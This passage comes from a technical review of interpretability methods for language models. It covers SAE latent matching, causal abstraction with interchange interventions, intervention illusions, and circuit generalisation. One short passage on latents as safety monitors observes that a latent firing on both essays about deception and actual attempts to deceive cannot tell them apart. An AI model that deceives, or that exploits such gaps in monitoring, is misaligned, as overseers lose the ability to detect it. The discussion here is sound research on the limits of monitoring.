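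In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" did much of what the general latent had done. The largest SAE had both a latent for the whole group and the specific ones. But the larger SAEs could also have more latents active at once (128 in the largest, 32 in the smallest). When the researchers raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the drop in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, and that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had too strong a sparsity penalty.

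Chanin and colleagues also saw less absorption when more latents could be active, but they doubt that adjusting size or sparsity is enough to remove it. They tested models that generate text, using SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the main experiments. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and suggest activations inside language models as a natural next step, so their results are good evidence that splitting isn't inevitable, but not yet that the latents in a language model's SAE will persist.

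In these results, 41% to 74% of latents also had no match in an SAE trained on different data. A researcher therefore has to check each latent before reusing its label in another SAE.

### When two latents count as the same

Such a check requires a definition of "same". Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, make the answer depend on a stated input distribution *D*. If *hⱼ* and *hₖ* are the activations of two latents, their activation similarity is

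$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[h_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}_D[h_k^2]}},$$

where E_D means the average over inputs from *D*. The similarity is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

Suppose one latent is active at strength 1 on texts about families, and another at strength 1 on texts about families or animals. On family texts alone, their similarity is 1. If half the texts are about families and half about animals, it is 0.5/√(0.5 × 1), or 0.71. If a tenth are about families and the rest are about animals, it drops to 0.32. Whether two latents count as the same can therefore depend on the collection of texts used to compare them.

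Comparing the latents' directions avoids this dependence but doesn't measure how similar their activations are. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and perfectly matching activations. Even latents with highly similar activations may differ in meaning or in their effect on the model's output.

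Splitting lowers the similarity as well. If a latent splits into several others with the same direction, each active on a separate part of the original's inputs, the original's similarity to each new latent is the square root of that part's share of the original's total squared activation. With two equal parts this is 0.71, and with eleven it is 0.30. Under a rule that requires a single match above 0.7, the original has no counterpart among the eleven latents, even though together they cover everything it did.

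To handle such cases, Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole SAEs at once. They weight each latent by its share of the SAE's total squared activation on *D*. They then use optimal transport, which moves one SAE's weights onto the other's while keeping the total penalty low. The penalty for moving a unit of weight between two latents is 2(1 − *ρ*). A latent's weight may be split among several counterparts, so the result is a set of fractions instead of a yes or no.

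Their example comes from SAEs with 64 latents, trained from different random starting points on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. A latent in one SAE and a latent in another both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On documents about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore had about 1.8 times the weight of the first on these documents, a difference that labeling both "mom, dad and my" would miss.

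The researchers also compared five such SAEs on animal stories and family stories, using 768 extracts for each topic. The average mismatch between two SAEs after matching was 1.028 for animal stories and 1.054 for family stories, a difference of about 2.6%. All ten pairs of SAEs agreed less on family stories. In a repeat of the analysis, about 64% of the difference came from changes in the latents' weights and 36% from changes in which latents were active together.

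The direction of this difference did not carry over to larger models. With ten SAEs each for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the confidence intervals for the difference between topics all included zero. But a small overall difference can hide larger ones, because changes in weights and in joint activity can cancel out, as they partly did in GPT-2.

### Latents that reach beyond the training data

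A latent may also apply to inputs unlike those the SAE was trained on. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, was active on images even though its SAE was trained only on text, probably because Claude represents the bridge similarly in both. The SAE's training data affect which directions it learns, and the model determines which other inputs produce activations along those directions.

Some latents respond both to discussions of a concept and to instances of it. One was active on general discussion of security vulnerabilities and on code that contained them. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on text that discusses safety problems might therefore detect actual instances of those problems. They call these observations very preliminary and warn against inferring too much from them.

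This breadth is also a disadvantage for a monitor, because a latent that is active on both an essay about deception and an attempt to deceive does not distinguish the two. Templeton and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

The researchers tested similar inputs and found that other latents responded to a narrower range of inputs. They first saw one latent respond to a misspelt variable name in Python. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and on other programming errors such as division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. They therefore labelled it as representing a broad variety of errors in code, and added that other latents probably represent errors that it misses. Latents for Python syntax sometimes also responded to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such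 as Haskell.

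## Dividing the inputs by which causal explanation fits

Activations show which inputs a unit responds to, but a researcher may also want to know on which inputs part of a network carries out a particular step of a calculation. The theory of *causal abstraction* gives such claims a precise meaning. The researcher writes down a simple causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. The claim holds if changing a variable affects the causal model's answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network affects the network's answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability research and warns against "just-so" stories unconnected to a network's internal workings.

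### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and a researcher thinks it first computes *P* = *X* + *Y* and then adds *Z*. To test this, the researcher picks two inputs, a *base* such as 4 + 2 + 8 and a *source* such as 3 + 9 + 7. In the causal model, *P* is 6 for the base and 12 for the source. Changing only *P* in the base to its source value gives 12 + 8 = 20.

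The researcher then runs the network on the base, but sets the part that supposedly holds *P* to the state it had on the source. This is an interchange intervention, which Huang and colleagues used on single neurons. An answer of 20 would support the hypothesis. An answer of 14, the base's ordinary sum, would mean the swap made no difference, and 19 would suggest that the part holds the source's whole sum.

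The part is often a set of directions rather than neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains the directions so that swapping activations along them produces the causal model's predicted answers as often as possible.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interventions on which the network and the causal model agree. For a collection *D* of base–source pairs (*b*, *s*),

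$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = C_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where *N* is the network's answer on the base after the swap, *C* is the causal model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 if not.

A swap with no effect passes these tests when *X* + *Y* is the same in the base and the source, because the predicted answer is then the base's ordinary sum. With numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, this happens in 6.7% of pairs.

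### What 70% accuracy means

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a causal model that scores 70% is mostly right or completely misleading about the network.

The same score can come from very different domains. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs. If an intervention succeeds exactly when the base and the source both belong to a certain set of about 840 inputs, accuracy is 0.84², or about 70%, and every intervention within that set succeeds. If each intervention instead has an independent 70% chance of success, the largest set within which every intervention succeeds has only about 15 inputs.

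In papers from 2020 and 2021, Geiger and colleagues dealt with this by looking for the largest set of inputs on which the match is perfect. This gives the claim a clear domain, but Pîslar and colleagues consider it too rigid, because a single failed intervention breaks the match. For example, suppose 100 inputs form 50 couples, and one of the two interventions within each couple fails while every other intervention succeeds. Only 50 of 9,900 interventions fail, so accuracy is 99.5%. But a perfect set can include only one input from each couple, so the largest one covers half of the inputs.

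### Several causal models for one network

Pîslar and colleagues relax the requirement by letting the researcher choose how much error to accept and by allowing different causal models to explain different inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then tested seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable *P*. In three, *P* is one input (*X*, *Y* or *Z*), in another three it is the sum of two inputs, and in the last it is the sum of all three. For each causal model and each layer, they used DAS to look for *P* in up to 256 directions of the residual stream.

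Through layer 4, the single-number models were highly accurate, so the network had not yet started adding. By layer 11, only the whole sum could be located. Between these layers, accuracy changed gradually, and only the whole-sum causal model was fully accurate. Among the pairs, *X* + *Y* was the most accurate, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so *X* is available when it processes *Y* but *Z* is not. The researchers conclude that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

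The whole-sum model, which Pîslar and colleagues call the *trivial model*, was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it does not show how the network computes the sum.

A combined causal model divides the inputs into sets and applies a different causal model to each. In one of their illustrations, the network adds *X* + *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, adds *Y* + *Z* first when *X* is 4 to 6, and follows the trivial model when *X* is above 6. The *strength* of such a hypothesis is the share of inputs that have a non-trivial model:

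$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

In the illustration, *X* is above 6 for 40% of inputs, so strength is 60%. There is a tradeoff between strength and accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but zero strength. Assigning them all to "*X* + *Y* first" raises strength to 100%, and accuracy is then whatever that model achieves across all inputs.

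### Finding the sets

To choose the sets, Pîslar and colleagues build an *evaluation graph* for each causal model. Every input is a point, and the line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the intervention succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in only one, and 0 if it fails in both. The accuracy for a set of *n* inputs is the average weight over all its pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{2\sum w}{n(n-1)}.$$

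The researcher sets a minimum accuracy *λ*, and the algorithm then does the following:

1. For each causal model, it sorts the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in that model's graph.
2. It adds inputs to a set in this order as long as the set's accuracy stays at or above *λ*.
3. It assigns the largest of the resulting sets to the corresponding causal model, removes those inputs and starts again.

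When no causal model can take any more inputs, the rest go to the trivial model.

For example, suppose a graph has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The lines *ab*, *ac* and *bc* have weight 1, *ad* has weight 0.5, and *bd* and *cd* have weight 0. Input *a* is the best connected, followed by *b* and *c*, then *d*.

| Set | Successful interventions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 2 of 2 | 1 |
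| *a*, *b*, *c* | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |

With *λ* = 1, the algorithm returns *a*, *b* and *c* as the domain of the causal model, with a strength of 3/4. With *λ* = 0.5, all four inputs qualify and the strength rises to 1, although five of the six interventions that involve *d* fail.

If the threshold is below 1, an input can belong to the domain even if the causal model does not fit it. For example, in a set of ten inputs where every intervention among nine of them succeeds and every intervention involving the tenth fails, 36 of the 45 pairs succeed, which is exactly 80%.

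The algorithm is also a heuristic and may miss the largest set, because it places an input that pairs well with many others early in the order even if those others don't pair well with each other. The true strength for the given directions and threshold is therefore at least as high as the one it finds.

### Tests on arithmetic and logic

Pîslar and colleagues applied the algorithm to layer 7 for the arithmetic task, which has 1,000 inputs. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combinations of causal models covered more inputs than any of their member models did alone, but at 0.8 there was no difference.

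The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (not True and False)". Each formula has two truth values joined by "and" or "or", and three places where a "not" may appear, which makes 64 inputs. The network could evaluate a formula from the inside out, or it could first move the outer "not" inside the brackets, swapping "and" and "or". The researchers wrote causal models for the steps of both methods and tested them at layer 10.

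At full accuracy, each causal model alone covered at most 50% of the inputs. A combination of two models covered 75%. The variable in one was the first truth value, and the variable in the other was that value after applying any "not" directly in front of it. Another combination covered 88%. Its two variables were whether a "not" comes before the first value, and what the first value becomes after applying both that "not" and the outer one.

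However, an intervention that does nothing could achieve some of this coverage. The first truth value is "True" in 32 of the formulas. Swapping this value between any two of them changes nothing in the causal model, so the predicted answer is always the base input's ordinary answer. A swap with no effect on the network would therefore pass all of these tests and cover 50% of the inputs. A second causal model could cover 16 of the remaining 32 formulas in the same way, bringing the total to 75%.

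The paper does not compare its results with this baseline. Coverage of 50% or 75% matches the baseline, so it is weak evidence that the interventions had the right effect, though it does not show that they had no effect. The 88% is better evidence, because an ineffective swap could not exceed 75% with those two causal models.

The threshold of 0.8, at which every causal model covered all 64 formulas, is also easy to reach. Swapping the first truth value between random formulas changes the correct answer only a quarter of the time, so an ineffective swap would score about 0.75. The arithmetic task is more demanding, because an ineffective swap could cover only 10% of inputs with one causal model, for instance the 100 inputs that share a value of *X*. Researchers could avoid the problem by leaving out pairs in which the swap is not predicted to change the base input's answer.

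Dividing the inputs also reduces the number of interventions that affect a combined model's accuracy, because only pairs of inputs within the same set are counted. If two sets contain 50% and 25% of the inputs, pairs within a set make up about 31% of all pairs, and a failed swap between the two sets would not lower the accuracy.

### Whether the set can be described

The algorithm returns a list of inputs, while the illustration with *X* at most 3 uses a rule. Pîslar and colleagues do not test whether their lists follow any rule. Without a rule, a list is hard to use as a statement of domain. Specifying an arbitrary 750 of 1,000 inputs takes about 800 yes-or-no answers, and the list can't be extended to other inputs, such as sums with numbers above 10.

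A researcher can test whether a new input belongs to the set by running interchange interventions between it and known members. To predict this before running them, the researcher would have to find a rule from some of the inputs, such as "*X* is at most 3", and check whether the causal model is as accurate on other inputs that fit the rule.

Such a check matters because the algorithm selects the set using the same interventions that determine its score. The directions may also have adapted to these inputs. For the logic task, the researchers trained the directions on 4,096 base–source pairs, as many as 64 inputs can form. High coverage may therefore partly reflect a good fit to those pairs.

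A set of inputs that no simple rule describes could still be informative. It might show that the network's behaviour depends on something the researcher has not thought of, or that the network shifts gradually from one computation to another, with no sharp boundary between them.

### Internal states that no input produces

An interchange intervention combines parts of two internal states, which may create a state the network never enters by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the intervention can then produce the predicted answer through a route the network does not normally use.

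Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant* because it could affect the output but is always zero.

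For a direction *v* of length 1, the state after a swap is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Let *v* point halfway between the first two units. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the swap produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if *v* carried the number, and interchange accuracy for this direction is 100%. But the third unit still holds 1. The difference in the disconnected first unit has activated the dormant second unit, which no ordinary input does.

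Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other, so the correct next word is the recipient's name. They searched for a direction that represents which name comes first, both in a layer of neurons that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task and in the residual stream. They measured how much a swap reduced the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names. A reduction of 100% closes the gap, and anything higher reverses it on average.

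| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the layer had a much larger effect than swapping the entire layer, and most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect. They don't reject these interventions altogether, because they think the direction in the residual stream does represent the order of the names.

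In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real carrier. When Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part, the swap from 1 to 5 produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer too. They also see nothing wrong with finding that a network can compute something in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where a rotation of the hidden units exchanges the roles of the directions. They say that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix different components.

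Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a single one can matter without changing many predictions. Wu and colleagues reply that lowering the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would close about half of the gap between the two names without changing the answer.

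The reply is convincing on this point, because anyone who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected the direction in the layer of neurons. But the copying network shows that an intervention can reach perfect accuracy through a route the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues say that a score of 100% makes the causal model a faithful account of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed, which is a narrower claim than one about how the network normally computes its answers. The disagreement may also be smaller than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

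*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) later showed that a variety of common interventions, not just one, produce states outside a network's normal range. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others activate hidden pathways. The paper reduces both kinds by penalizing unusual states during training, but only in simple settings, and it offers no general way to tell them apart. Size alone can't distinguish them, because a large departure can be harmless. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), part of the difficulty is that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

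The same doubt applies to the sets that Pîslar and colleagues found. If a set has perfect accuracy, mixing the states of its inputs produces the predicted result, but the network may not perform the same steps on those inputs when nobody intervenes.

### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

The choice of directions raises a more general difficulty. DAS rotates the activations, so it can find only variables that lie along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any reversible transformation of a layer's activations, they can match any algorithm to any network that meets five conditions:

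- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be lined up with the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the transformation distinguish every input, so it can map each one to whatever values the algorithm assigns it. The third lets it turn any mixture of these values into a state that gives the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

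They also trained such transformations. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output whether the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear transformations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons are no longer separate there. Non-linear transformations gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, but they also gave above 80% for networks with random weights.

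They also used the two-name task on Pythia language models, testing an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. A non-linear transformation reached 100% accuracy even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In that case, a causal model's success is not evidence of what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues found much the same for descriptions of SAE latents.

In practice, the transformations could not match every algorithm. One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50% with every type of transformation. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the transformation they trained.

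*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that, under loose definitions, a physical system such as a wall or a rock could count as running almost any program.

One reply is to allow only linear transformations, as Pîslar and colleagues do. The theorem does not apply to linear transformations, and in the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, they came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own performance. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. If a network stored *X* + *Y* in a non-linear form on some inputs, a linear search would wrongly exclude those inputs from the domain. A search that allowed every transformation would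 include all inputs, leaving the domain without a boundary. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these extremes and recommend deciding case by case.

Another reply is to test the match on new inputs, because the theorem guarantees only that a transformation exists, not that it will work beyond the inputs used to find it. In the experiments with names, the transformations worked on new sentences containing names from the training data, but accuracy was low when the test names were different from the training names.

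## From one task to all text, the role of a component

The best-known account of what attention heads do is based on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Makelov and colleagues used the same kind of sentence to test interventions. The account describes a *circuit*, a small set of a model's components and connections that can produce a behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. Each head in the circuit gets a role, such as "moves names". The evidence for these roles comes from prompts built on a few templates, and a head may do something different, or something more general, in other text.

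### How three heads became "name movers"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to". The correct next word is "Anna", the indirect object. The researchers wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

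To find the heads that affect the answer directly, they developed *path patching*. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a version containing three unrelated names. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) greatly reduced the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names, while replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it.

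The three helpful heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, gave an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name. The more attention a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's score (correlation above 0.81). When the researchers simulated a head attending only to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called the three heads name movers.

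The full circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, others stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

The templates limit these claims. The copying test used only names, so it can't distinguish a head that moves names from one that moves words of any kind. To disable a component, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This average removes information about which name is correct but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. Comparing two names also ignores the other possible words, and GPT-2 gave the correct name a probability of only 49% on average.

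The templates also repeat only one of the two names, so the correct answer is always the name that occurs once. Someone who tested only these sentences could not tell what the circuit would do if both names were repeated.

### Repeating the other name

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by adding a few words that repeat the other name, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna was happy. Paul gave a ball to". Both names now appear twice, so an algorithm that removes repeated names would have none left. In another variant, Anna is mentioned three times, so an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would answer "Paul".

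The table shows the average gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names on 200 prompts of each type. A gap of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

| Mentions of the correct name | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 did worse on the new prompts but still preferred the correct name. The original circuit did better than the full model, which counts as a failure because the circuit is supposed to explain the model's behavior. With three mentions, the circuit's gap in favor of the correct name was about 2.6 times as large as the model's.

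Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to disable every connection outside the circuit. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second mention of the giver, Paul, whose name is the only one repeated in the original templates. The new prompts also repeat Anna's name, but the circuit lacks the connections needed to detect this, so it always suppresses "Paul" and gives the right answer. The full model works differently. Its head 8.6, for example, attends about equally to the two repeated names, but strongly favours Paul's when the circuit is isolated.

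The researchers then searched for a new circuit on each type of prompt. Both new circuits contained all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections. The circuit for two mentions added 10 connections from Anna's second mention, and the circuit for three mentions added another 10 from her third. The new circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's score gap.

The heads therefore kept their roles, but the algorithm meant to summarise the circuit did not hold on the new prompts. When both names are repeated, the model must also select which one to suppress. Head 2.2 seems to contribute to this selection by attending mostly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is correct. The heads' unchanged roles are good evidence that the label "name mover" applies beyond the original templates, but the new prompts are still about two named people and a gift.

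### Different wording and different tokens

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They searched for a circuit on each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on related variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Four of those 7 pairs came from the two-name task, so the heads' success on Nainani and colleagues' prompts does not extend to every rewording.

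Some of these failures may be small, because Rai and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the loss exceeded sampling noise. Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from one task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then answers a question about one of the boxes. But some losses were large. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

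Searching on a more varied dataset does not solve this problem on its own. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and box questions in equal parts, they found a single circuit in Llama that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, which suggests that the mixed circuit contained two mechanisms. They propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. This separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. For the other pairs, it was not consistently more informative than a random grouping.

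It is also risky to infer different mechanisms from differences between circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections that appeared for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency ranges alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency found different circuits.

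Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did detect different mechanisms. Their result for Pythia is therefore reasonable evidence that token frequency doesn't change the mechanism for copying, at least at the level of whole components. This doesn't conflict with the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because changing the syntax or the number of people may affect a model in ways that replacing common words with rare ones does not. To find the domain of a circuit, researchers need to test that circuit on new inputs, since a new search may find different connections even when the mechanism is the same.

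### One head across the training distribution

A component that matters for one task may matter just as much for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. With one search method, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 89% of any one example's circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. With a different search method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but few of those neurons recurred across examples. A head's role in one task may therefore be a special case of a general role.

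This happened with head 10.7, one of the two heads that worked against the correct name. Wang and colleagues called it a *negative name mover* because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They found that it lowers the score of any word that earlier layers predict and that has already occurred in the text. For example, earlier layers predict "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. The head had appeared to be specific to names because the words that the model copies on the two-name templates are names.

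To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues compared two ways of altering it:

- They replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with an average.
- They kept only the part that fits copy suppression and averaged out the rest. This part comes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts as the next token, and it includes only the effect of lowering each token's own score.

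After each alteration, they measured how much the probabilities of the next token had changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *π* is the original distribution and *π′* the altered one, the divergence is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_w \pi(w)\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi'(w)},$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText and calculated

$$\text{effect explained} = 1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{whole contribution averaged out}}} = 76.9\%.$$

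For example, if averaging out the whole contribution changed the distribution by 0.0100 and keeping only copy suppression left a change of 0.0023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect.

The 77% is an average weighted toward tokens on which the head has a large effect, so it isn't the share of texts on which the head performs copy suppression. The description fits those tokens better, and it explained 88.1% of the effect in the 1% of cases in which the head mattered most. The measure also covers only the head's direct effect on the output, although this accounted for most of the head's effect on prediction error.

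The procedure also keeps the head's real attention to the tokens it retains, so the description doesn't have to predict how strongly the head will act. McDougall and colleagues say they don't explain exactly when or how much it does. Within these limits, the claim has a much clearer domain than "negative name mover". On text like GPT-2's training data, copy suppression accounts for about 77% of head 10.7's direct effect on the next-token distribution.

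### From one prompt to a recurring latent

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) start from a single prompt, an even narrower domain than a template. Their *attribution graph* shows which latents are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, processes the prompt, and estimates how much each latent contributes to the others and to the answer. The latents come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer of neurons computes. The researchers use the graph to form hypotheses, which they test by changing the latents' activations.

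Researchers look at other texts that activate a latent to find out whether it has the same role there. In the graph for a sum such as 36 + 59, some latents represent the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These latents are also active in texts that don't look like sums, including tables of measurements and academic citations. In a citation, the model can work out the year from the journal's volume number. For example, if a journal published its first volume in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

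The feature's activity across such different texts is better evidence for the label "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" than any single graph. But activity alone doesn't establish a causal role, so researchers still need to intervene on the feature in the new context.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs trace the model's steps only partially, and that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases therefore show that a mechanism exists on some prompts, but not how often the model uses it. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread says that these graphs omit the computations that determine where heads attend. A graph could show that information about a name reached the end of a sentence, but not why a head attended to that name.

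There is some evidence that circuits generalize across languages. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, points to Anthropic's finding that a model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. In a multilingual version of the two-name task, they found the same components at work across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A claim about which heads are involved could therefore hold for more languages than a claim about what information those heads use.

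### What an average effect can hide

Most of the results above are averages over a dataset. Suppose a researcher sets each of three latents to zero on 200 two-name prompts and measures how much the gap between the correct and incorrect names shrinks. The recipient's name comes first in half of the prompts and the giver's in the other half.

| Prompts | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
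| Recipient named first (100) | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Giver named first (100) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The claim "this latent helps GPT-2 identify the recipient" is true across the dataset only for latent A, although all three latents seem equally important on average. Latent B has no effect on half of the prompts, and latent C makes the model worse at the task when the recipient comes first, since removing it widens the gap.

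The averages also depend on the mixture of prompts, even when the latents stay the same. If 150 of the 200 prompts named the recipient first, the average would still be 0.6 for latent A but would fall to 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

Latent B resembles a real SAE latent described in an informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*. That latent seemed important for the two-name task as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the giver's name came first. The note also reports that, on a set of questions about gun rights, stronger steering smoothly increased the average probability of the intended answer but lowered that probability for a significant fraction of the questions.

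Franco and colleagues traced a separate GPT-2 circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits formed clusters, which also depended heavily on the order of the names. A single circuit for the whole task would combine these clusters.

The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its average. In the invented example, the standard deviation would be 0 for latent A, 0.6 for B and 1.0 for C. But with real data, effects also vary for reasons unrelated to any meaningful subgroup. A researcher who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will probably find one that, by chance, seems to matter. It is safer to choose the subgroups in advance, or to check a discovered subgroup on fresh prompts.

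### From one model to another

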